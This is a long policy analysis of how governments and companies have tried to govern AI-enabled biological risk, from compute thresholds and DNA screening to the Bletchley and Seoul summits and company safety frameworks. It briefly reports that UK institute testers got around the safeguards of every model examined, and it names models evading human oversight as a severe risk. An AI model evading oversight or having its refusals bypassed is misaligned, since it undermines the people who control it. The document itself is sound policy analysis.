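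A beginner can ask a chatbot a vague question and get an explanation, but a DNA model outputs a string of thousands of letters, and only someone with training can tell whether it is interesting or make it in a laboratory. In RAND's podcast, Guerra distinguishes the danger of "uplift" from that of "novelty", meaning weapons that do not exist in nature. Chatbots are the main concern for uplift to novices, and biological models for novelty. The order's CBRN example refers to non-experts, so it describes the chatbot problem and fits biological models badly.

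Refusals and filters depend on the wording of a request, but a request to a DNA model may be only a DNA sequence. Developers of these models have instead tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data or limiting who may use the model.

The order's drafters expected some biological models to pass 10²³, and at least one already had. The formula from the first section gives estimates for several well-known models from the sizes their developers have published.

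| Model | Developer | Output | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | Arc Institute and Stanford University | DNA | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Evo 2 (smaller version) | Arc Institute and partners | DNA | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap and Tsinghua University | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
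| ESM3 (largest version) | EvolutionaryScale | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 (larger version) | Arc Institute and partners | DNA | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and the larger Evo 2 clearly passed the threshold. The smaller Evo 2 is so close to it that rounding decides the matter. None came near 10²⁶; the largest total in the table is about a forty-fifth of that.

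The threshold would still have applied to few of them. BioMap, a Chinese company, described xTrimoPGLM in July 2023, before Biden signed the order, and the Bureau's proposed rule covered only American persons and organisations and people located in the United States. Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. An American start-up announced the remaining model, ESM3, in June 2024, while the order was in force.

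### Working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria

The best-known demonstration of what such systems can do also used the Evo models. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria but not people. The team released a preliminary version in September 2025, and *Science* published the paper on 6 August 2026.

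The researchers started from a phage that has only 11 genes and that biologists have studied for decades. They gave both models extra training on related phages, generated thousands of candidate genomes and used other software to discard the unpromising ones. They had nearly 300 of the designs made as DNA and tested them on a harmless strain of bacteria. Sixteen worked, and these phages differed from any known in nature. A mixture of them quickly overcame two bacterial strains that had become resistant to the original phage, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do. Overcoming such resistance is the medical purpose of the research, since doctors would like to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

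It was the first time anyone had used a generative model to design a whole working genome, and it weakens the argument that these models can only adjust single proteins. It does not show that they could design a virus that infects people. King and colleagues chose their starting phage partly because it is small, safe and unusually well understood, and they had to develop new software and laboratory methods. The work is also not evidence of uplift to novices, because the researchers were specialists at some of the best-equipped institutions in the field.

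Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the team also excluded viral pathogens from the models' training data, out of concern that the models might otherwise design viruses that could harm people.

### Why compute is a poor guide to biological danger

A regulator relying on the order would have learned of at most one of the two models used in the phage experiment. The versions of Evo that the researchers used have 7 billion parameters each, fewer than the "tens of billions" in the order's definition. Evo 1 used about an eighth of the compute in the lower threshold, and Evo 2 used about as much as the threshold.

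The extra training matters even less to the total. The team used about 15,000 phage genomes of roughly 5,000 letters each, and Evo treats each letter as a token. One pass through them takes about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or about a thirty-thousandth of the threshold. Yet this step turned a general model of DNA into one that could write a particular kind of virus. Before it, neither model could reproduce the genome that the researchers took as their template.

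A model's danger probably depends more on the choice of training data than on the amount of compute. A large model trained without the genomes of human viruses may be less dangerous than a small one trained with them, but an operation count does not reflect that difference. The order distinguished biological data from other data but did not separate harmless biological data from dangerous data, so developers would have had to report a huge model of plant proteins but not a modest model of pathogens.

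The word "primarily" also leaves a gap in the biological threshold. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, 60% of them on text and 40% on DNA, the DNA alone accounts for 4 × 10²⁴ operations, forty times the biological threshold. But the training is not primarily biological and the total is below 10²⁶, so the developer does not have to report the model under either threshold.

Compute has some value as a signal. When King and colleagues prompted the models, before any extra training, to write phage-like sequences, a standard classifier recognised 34–38% of Evo 2's outputs as viral, against 19–33% of Evo 1's. Evo 2 was trained with more compute, although it also had different training data and other improvements. Larger models may well be better at this work on average, but a regulator needs to know which particular model is dangerous, and the number of operations is little help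 with that.

### One class or two

The case for regulating biological models apart from frontier AI starts with these differences. A university laboratory that builds a protein model doesn't have the staff of a company such as OpenAI, so rules written for one would suit the other badly. The two kinds of model also need different tests, because asking a protein model exam questions would reveal nothing. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, evaluate the most advanced biological design tools for their particular risks. The recommendation covers non-commercial tools, which matters because academics build many of the leading models.

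Drug companies tend to keep their tools and data private, which already limits access. Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that open tools and data, including those from universities, are the greater worry. A rule based on the revenue or computing budget of large AI companies would not cover those tools and data.

Supporters of a single class reply that the boundary between chatbots and biological tools is disappearing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the companies' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes this argument. AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools through a whole project, from the scientific reasoning to the automated laboratory. Such an agent could choose a tool, run it and interpret the result for someone who could do none of these things alone, so people without training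 could use a DNA model. Separate tests of the chatbot and the DNA model might find neither dangerous, even if the two could be dangerous when combined.

This argument makes a much stronger case for testing than for imposing duties on the developers of biological tools. If the danger lies in combining these tools with general-purpose models, someone should test the combination. The developer of the general-purpose model is usually best placed to do so because it decides which tools its agents can reach. That does not mean the biologists who built a protein model should have to publish safety frameworks and guard their parameters like a frontier company. Most of their work serves medicine, and treating all of it as a weapons risk would harm patients as well as researchers. A separate, lighter regime for biological tools, with joint tests for agents that use them, would address most of the concern.

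### Controlling synthetic DNA instead

A government could also control the step that turns a design into something physical, rather than the models. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from companies, which can screen orders by checking the customer and looking for sequences that could contribute to a weapon. Screening works the same way whether the design came from Evo, a chatbot or a person with a textbook, so nobody has to decide which models are dangerous.

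*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. It also illustrates that cost is no longer much of an obstacle: synthesizing one viral genome cost $300,000 in 2002, while the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

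Biden's order pursued this approach alongside the compute thresholds. It told the White House science office to write a screening framework, which appeared in April 2024. Agencies that funded biological research were to require their grant-holders to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, which would give DNA companies a commercial reason to screen but not compel them to. The order also called for stress tests of the screening systems. In May 2025, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework.

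Screening has limits that AI may make worse. Companies have generally compared orders with lists of known dangerous sequences, and CSIS describes such measures as uneven. Lists work well against copies of the sequences on them, but resemblance is a less reliable warning when a model can write new sequences with familiar functions. The sixteen phages, which differed from all known ones, are a harmless example. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want screeners to judge a sequence by its likely function. They also want makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, to check who their customers are. Screening also does nothing about an organism that someone obtains from nature or steals from a laboratory.

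Some proposals connect the models to the screening. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, by Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), describes how design tools could keep a tamper-evident log that a DNA company could receive with an order. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also lists checking such logs before synthesis among its preferred measures. A log would give the screener some of the context that a bare sequence lacks. But Berke and colleagues say that institutions have little capacity to review the logs, and they recommend working out who would govern the system before spending more on the technology.

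### The American position in August 2026

By April 2026, nothing equivalent had replaced the revoked order's provisions on AI and biosecurity, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a paper from a weekend hackathon that month. The paper examined 14 American and 4 British policy instruments as they apply to protein design, and also concluded that most controls apply only after a model has produced its design. A hackathon paper is weak evidence, but two larger reports that August proposed many of the controls it describes as missing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, selects models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

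RAND's August report recommends nine measures that together would limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse and discourage attempts. It focuses on events at least ten times as severe as Covid-19. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which implies that there is time to act before an emergency. She favours tiered access, in which anyone could use most biological data but only verified scientists could obtain the data most open to misuse. Like the Evo team, she would control data, which avoids the difficulties of counting operations. But tiered access would slow research for scientists who lack the right credentials, and somebody would have to decide which data are dangerous without publishing a guide to them.

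Sherwood-Randall, Biden's homeland security adviser when he signed the order, would go further towards binding rules. Her report, published on 18 August, proposes federal regulation of advanced models and automated laboratories that exceed set thresholds of compute and biological capability, "independently or when combined". By including combinations, the report accepts the Forum's point about agents and tools. Developers would have to test for biological risks before release and report incidents afterwards, under standards set by CAISI or another federal body. The report treats biological data, biological tools and DNA synthesis separately, and would make screening mandatory. It suggests encouraging compliance with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. Under another proposal from the Belfer Center, the Harvard institute that published the report,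 licensed private auditors would enforce the safeguards on frontier models, and the government would define the required results.

Sherwood-Randall's plan again uses a compute threshold, but pairs it with a capability test. The pairing makes sense for general-purpose models, because developers can use the compute threshold to know early that tests are coming. For biological models, the plan would have to rely almost entirely on the capability test, since a compute threshold low enough to include Evo 1 would also include a great many models that pose no threat.

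## The Bletchley Park summit, 2023

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety, hosted by the British government. In the Bletchley Declaration, they warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and singled out the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Biden's order used compute thresholds to decide which models companies had to report. The Declaration's category instead depends on how a model compares with the best ones of the day, so it changes as the technology improves.

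### How Britain chose the subject

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. That September, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public and participants, explained that the summit would focus on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as an attacker using new AI capabilities in a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that did not follow human intentions. Officials argued that these risks were new and urgent and that governments had to discuss them together, whereas other forums were already dealing with AI's other harms.

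British officials wrote that their definition of "frontier AI" built on several that "civil society and corporate actors" already used. A likely source is the Frontier Model Forum's definition from July. The Forum counted only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, while the officials also counted models that matched them, so their category included GPT-4. On 7 September ministers also renamed the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, an expert team with £100 million of funding, the Frontier AI Taskforce, as they told the UK Parliament that month.

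Companies had an early chance to comment. At the start of September, the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began discussions with other countries and leading AI developers. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also met civil society groups. The four official workshops, with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, did not take place until 11 to 25 October. The scope had been public since 26 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The workshops could therefore influence the discussion but came too late to have much effect on its subject.

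### Two versions of the definition

In October the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that eight outside experts had reviewed. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The main examples in 2023 were the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The paper leaves out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold because they can do fewer kinds of task.

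*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, repeats this definition but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The September introduction had already allowed for such systems, because officials could not predict how narrow or general the riskiest future AI would be.

With this addition, a general-purpose model counts as frontier AI if it performs as well as the best models, whether or not it is dangerous, while a narrow model counts if it could cause harm. The test for narrow models resembles the one Anderljung and colleagues had proposed for general-purpose models, although they had deliberately excluded narrow ones. Under the Declaration's wording, governments could treat some specialised biological models as frontier AI.

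The signatories could also decline to count a narrow system as frontier AI, because they did not define "relevant" or "specific". The phrase about matching today's most advanced models comes at the end of the sentence, so it could apply to narrow systems too. If it does, it is unclear what a protein-design program would have to match, since it cannot do most of what GPT-4 does.

### A line that moves

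"Today's most advanced models" could mean the best models of November 2023, which would fix the standard at roughly the level of GPT-4. The category would then grow quickly, because developers can reach a given level more cheaply each year. "Today" could also mean the day someone applies the definition, so that the standard rises as the best models improve. The government probably intended the second meaning, since it promised in the introduction to work out where the frontier was and where it might move.

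The table applies both meanings, and a definition based on danger, to three invented general-purpose models.

| Invented model | Could help a novice make a weapon | Standard fixed in 2023 | Standard moves with the best model | Definition based on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2023 | Yes | Covered | Not covered by 2026 | Covered |
| Small downloadable model of 2026 that performs equally well | Yes | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
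| Best model of 2026, which its developer has made harmless | No | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Under a moving standard, a model can drop out of the category as soon as a competitor releases a better one. The definition also doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A model might be worse than the leading models at mathematics and programming but equal to them at biology, and governments could disagree about whether it met the definition.

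This matters most for models that anyone can download, since nobody can withdraw them and users can keep improving them. An old model could therefore become more dangerous after it drops out of the category.

A moving standard is still a sensible way to choose which models to examine first, which was roughly the summit's purpose. Marginal risk comes mainly from models that can do something existing ones cannot, and testers know least about the newest models. But the standard would work poorly for deciding which models to restrict, because a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears.

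### How confident officials were about biology

*Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper, was cautious about biological weapons. It said that models could already tailor scientific knowledge to the user and had some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Models could do more when connected to web search, specialist software or laboratory robots. They might also make biological design tools easier to use, although the paper's definition of frontier AI excluded those tools.

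The British government organised the summit partly around biological uplift, but its own discussion paper heavily qualified these warnings. According to the paper, experts disagreed about the size of the risk, the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", and significant barriers remained for new laboratory work. Most importantly, the paper acknowledged that it was unclear whether models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because no study had yet controlled for them. The MIT classroom exercise, for example, had no control group.

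One sentence in the paper is much more confident, predicting that frontier AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower barriers for less sophisticated attackers. But this sentence introduces a section on cyberattacks and disinformation as well as weapons, and the evidence for cyberattacks was stronger. Criminals had claimed to be using ChatGPT to write malicious software, and AI-assisted scams had already happened.

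Some of the caution disappeared at the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the chairs of the summit's eight roundtables, reports that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. This is a modest claim of uplift, but the summary cites no study comparing a model with the internet. The government published the summaries as chair of the summit, not as its own policy.

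The Declaration is vaguer. The signatories wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models amplifying disinformation. They did not mention weapons, pathogens or novices. They said they were concerned because nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict. This is a reasonable argument for research and testing, but a regulator cannot use it to tell when a model has become too dangerous.

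### What the countries agreed to do

The 28 countries included Britain, the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Ukraine and several EU members. The European Union also joined in its own right. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Russia is not on the list. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI.

All 28 countries except Israel already belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Declaration does not refer to the treaty, so there is little evidence that it helped to bring China and the United States together. The vagueness of the commitments probably helped more. The governments agreed to:

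- identify the risks they were all concerned about and study them together;
- develop their own policies based on those risks;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- meet again in 2024, which they did in Seoul.

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not agree on a compute threshold, a required test or a level of danger at which a developer had to stop. They accepted no inspections, and the Declaration has no penalties. They said that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The governments also promised to develop policies, but noted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and laws. A country that signed could still define frontier AI however it liked, or leave it undefined.

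It was still unusual for the United States and China to sign the same description of the danger. The summit also gave governments a common source of evidence. They supported a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, which the British government announced to Parliament afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the source of several definitions in the first section, is a later edition of that report.

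### What the agenda left out

Critics thought the summit was concentrating on the wrong dangers. Shortly before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, published an open letter that called it a missed opportunity and complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, describes a related objection from some machine-learning researchers, who thought the summit focused on catastrophes that were still somewhat hypothetical.

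The organisers had answered part of this criticism in advance. In the introduction they wrote that they did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or the automation of jobs. They considered existing bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, better suited to those problems. Britain would handle them at home through its plans for regulating AI. With about 100 participants and two days, the summit needed a narrow subject.

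This is a fair answer on discrimination, where courts and regulators already had laws to apply. It is weaker on jobs, because a discussion at the OECD does not give workers any say in what companies build. It does not cover concentration of power, because the organisers left it off the list of problems for other forums. Their own discussion paper had said that market concentration could worsen other risks, and had included sections on bias and the labour market, so officials knew about the subjects that critics wanted to discuss.

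Some participants raised them anyway. The roundtable on AI in society, chaired by the former European politician Marietje Schaake, concluded that existing frontier AI was an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. Scientists at another roundtable warned about the concentration of power that had occurred with the internet. The Declaration mentions fairness, privacy and bias mitigation in its opening paragraphs, but its programme of work deals only with the risks of frontier AI.

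### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

The summit's most lasting British result was the AI Safety Institute, which the government formed from the Frontier AI Taskforce that November. Its staff test advanced models and do research but cannot block a model's release.

The institute published its first test results in May 2024. It had put more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions to a group of leading language models, which it did not name. Several answered about as well as people with PhD-level training, but the results did not show whether access to the models would make it easier for someone to build a chemical or biological weapon.

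On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks to security. His first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

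Accounts differed on how much had changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start", as UKAuthority reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, saw a turn away from safety. He noted that Britain had just refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would no longer work on bias and freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, criticised a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of the government's growing interest in military uses of frontier AI.

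For biological weapons, the institute's name made little difference. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalls that the institute's original aims included addressing chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over superintelligent AI. Loss of control also remained a concern in 2025. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle promised that the institute would test models from any country, "open or closed", and referred to Bengio's warning about AI without human direction. The promise also shows that the institute did not intend to limit itself to the American companies it had agreements with.

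The institute's scope did change at the edges, as it took on more work on crime and gave up questions of bias that its founding plan had included under effects on society. Hogarth was right about the institute's main priorities, but Birtwhistle had reason to worry about the rest, because the harms that the summit had left to other forums now had less of a place in the institute too.

The institute continued to publish biological findings under its new name. In December 2025 it reported that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory task as non-experts with only the internet. The 2023 discussion paper had identified the lack of such a comparison. But the result covered only written plans, and Hong and colleagues found no such advantage in laboratory work. The institute also reported that its testers had found ways around the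 safeguards of every system they examined, although this took much longer with some newer models. A model's underlying capability therefore matters even when its developer has trained it to refuse.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a second organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use frontier AI to defend against disease. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as the first organisation in the world devoted to AI biosecurity. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. Its first tasks are to help detect biological threats earlier and to help develop vaccines and treatments faster. It will work with the national agencies for human health, animal health and defence science.

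The government will contribute £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Credits for computing and models, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Credits for models, access to them and technical support |

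Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds biological AI models, will join as research partners. The government did not put a value on their contributions.

The total of £300 million therefore overstates the lab's budget. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are providing credits and access instead of cash. The lab cannot use credits to pay a virologist or rent a laboratory. Each company also sets the price of its own models, so £100 million of credits may cost a company considerably less than that to provide. But the access could still be valuable, since developers may restrict some of their most capable biological models to trusted users.

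The institute's testers have to decide which models to examine and what counts as dangerous. The lab works on early warning, which can detect an outbreak whether it began naturally, by accident or with someone who had help from a chatbot, so its work does not depend on a definition of frontier AI. Earlier detection would also help against misuse of older models that no longer meet the changing definition but can still be downloaded.

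The lab's dependence on the companies revives the earlier concern about industry influence. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit, welcomed the lab in his role as Anthropic's head of international affairs (Reid, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, 2026). Anderljung and colleagues had recommended that officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. The conflict of interest would be more serious if the lab judged whether its donors' models were safe, but that remains the institute's job. The institute will receive another £120 million, more than the government is giving the lab (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A further £65 million will go to biological surveillance and to treatments and other countermeasures for the government's priority pathogens.

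## The Seoul commitments, 2024

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that frontier AI could be dangerous, but not on how dangerous a model had to be before its developer should stop. Britain and South Korea returned to that question at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised to set their own limits on severe risk and to withhold any model they could not keep within those limits. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared limits and named help with chemical or biological weapons as one of the dangers. Ten of the 16 companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, but the governments have not published any shared limits.

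### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 companies were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight-clause text.

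Clause I requires a company to assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Clause II requires it to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close its models come to them. The company should seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate. It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed them.

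Clause III covers the safeguards meant to keep risks below the thresholds. Under Clause IV, a company may continue to develop and release a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its thresholds. "In the extreme", when no safeguard can achieve this, the company promises not to develop or release the model at all. The other clauses deal with investment, internal responsibility and openness. Companies may keep details from the public if disclosure would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

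The company therefore decides what counts as severe, whether its model has reached that level and whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a weapons project from 0.5% to 0.9%, as in the earlier example. A company that set its threshold at a doubling of the chance could release the model without further safeguards, while one that set it at any measurable increase could not, yet both would have kept their promise. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted outside experts to write the standards and a regulator to enforce them, but the Commitments have no regulator and no penalties.

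The Commitments do not name any particular danger, so a company could sign them and write a framework that ignored biology. They apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. This definition follows Bletchley's but leaves out its addition about narrow AI, so it does not cover specialised biological models.

In a sentence of the preamble that later became important, the companies wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would explain any changes in public.

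### What the ministers promised

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is much more specific about biological weapons than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The other severe risk they described was a model that evades human oversight. They also affirmed the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Bletchley signatories had not mentioned, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges countries to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

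This description nearly defines dangerous uplift, but the ministers did not say how much assistance is meaningful or what to compare it with. They also left out help to governments.

The ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, so a country could discuss a proposal, reject it and still keep its word. Officials and journalists described this in stronger terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported in its headline that they would "set red lines".

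Neither document gave companies or governments the final say on thresholds. The companies were to take advice from governments when setting theirs, and the governments planned to identify theirs with help from the companies. Only the companies had promised to publish anything by a deadline, so their thresholds became the ones in use.

### The frameworks that companies published

Companies had started writing safety frameworks before Seoul. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The basic promise is that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. With the Seoul summit, governments came to expect the whole industry to follow the practice of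 these three companies.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used the same number. Ten of the twelve had signed the Commitments at Seoul, and Magic and NVIDIA joined afterwards.

| What METR looked for | Companies that have it | Companies that lack it |
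|---|---|---|
| Biological or CBRN weapons among the risks | 11 | Cohere |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Protection of the model's parameters | 11 | Naver |

All nine companies with capability thresholds included biology among the risks, although the Commitments did not call for it. This suggests that biological weapons had become the standard example of a severe risk. Only six companies had a biological threshold together with conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six were among the 16 companies that had promised at Seoul to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them.

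METR also counts strong and weak promises alike. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and release if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Naver wrote that there may "in theory" be cases in which it should not release a system. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

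The companies' biological thresholds share a main concern, which is that a person with little training could use a model to make a known weapon. Several companies add a higher level for experts who might create a new one. The companies differ more on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools, and Meta asks whether the model "uniquely" makes an attack possible.

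These baselines can produce different results for the same model. In the earlier example, a novice's chance of success was 0.5% with the internet, 0.8% with an older downloadable model and 0.9% with a new one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would count the full gain of 0.4 percentage points, but Amazon and Meta could count only the last 0.1 points. Amazon and Meta could therefore miss the gradual build-up of risk described earlier.

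xAI measures something else. It requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Commitments allow this, since a company may define its threshold by its safeguards. But the test shows how often a model refuses, and not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

### Late and missing frameworks

The 16 companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to fulfill their commitments. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part. This is a strict standard, and both Meta and xAI appear on METR's later list of companies with frameworks.

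An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list it keeps up to date, named seven signatories without a framework. NVIDIA had published one by December 2025, but six still had not: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, and two Chinese companies that had joined after the summit, 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Commitments provide for no formal consequences, so none of these companies faced any under them.

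Publishing a framework also did not mean that a company managed risk well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers ranked Anthropic first and gave three companies failing grades. Of those three, xAI had a framework. Mistral, which came last, had signed at Seoul but was still on METR's list of missing frameworks in December 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had never signed. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its grades reflect its own view of what companies should do, but these results give little reason to treat a signature as evidence of safety.

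### No shared thresholds in Paris or New Delhi

The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for the AI Action Summit in Paris, but it ended without shared thresholds. Its declaration was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and it noted the earlier voluntary commitments without specifying a level of danger. China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain, which had both supported the Seoul statement, did not. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI and did not adopt shared thresholds either.

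The summits' names reflect a change in political priorities, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" and then "impact". A few days after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic wrote that governments now prioritized competitiveness and economic growth, though the company had an interest in explaining why it was changing its own policy.

The explanation is probably technical as well as political. A shared threshold needs a shared test, and the companies had not found one that could establish whether a model gave dangerous help with biology. Governments would have had the same problem, and would also have had to agree on a baseline. Comparing each new model with those already available would have suited countries whose companies were behind the leaders, while a fixed baseline might have stopped those companies from catching up.

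The EU and California later wrote frameworks into law and required companies to have limits, but governments had not agreed on where those limits should be. The extracts in METR's survey show that developers define their own capability thresholds under both the EU's code of practice and California's law.

### China's position

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and argues that these companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers later made similar commitments within China. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had published a framework by December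 2025.

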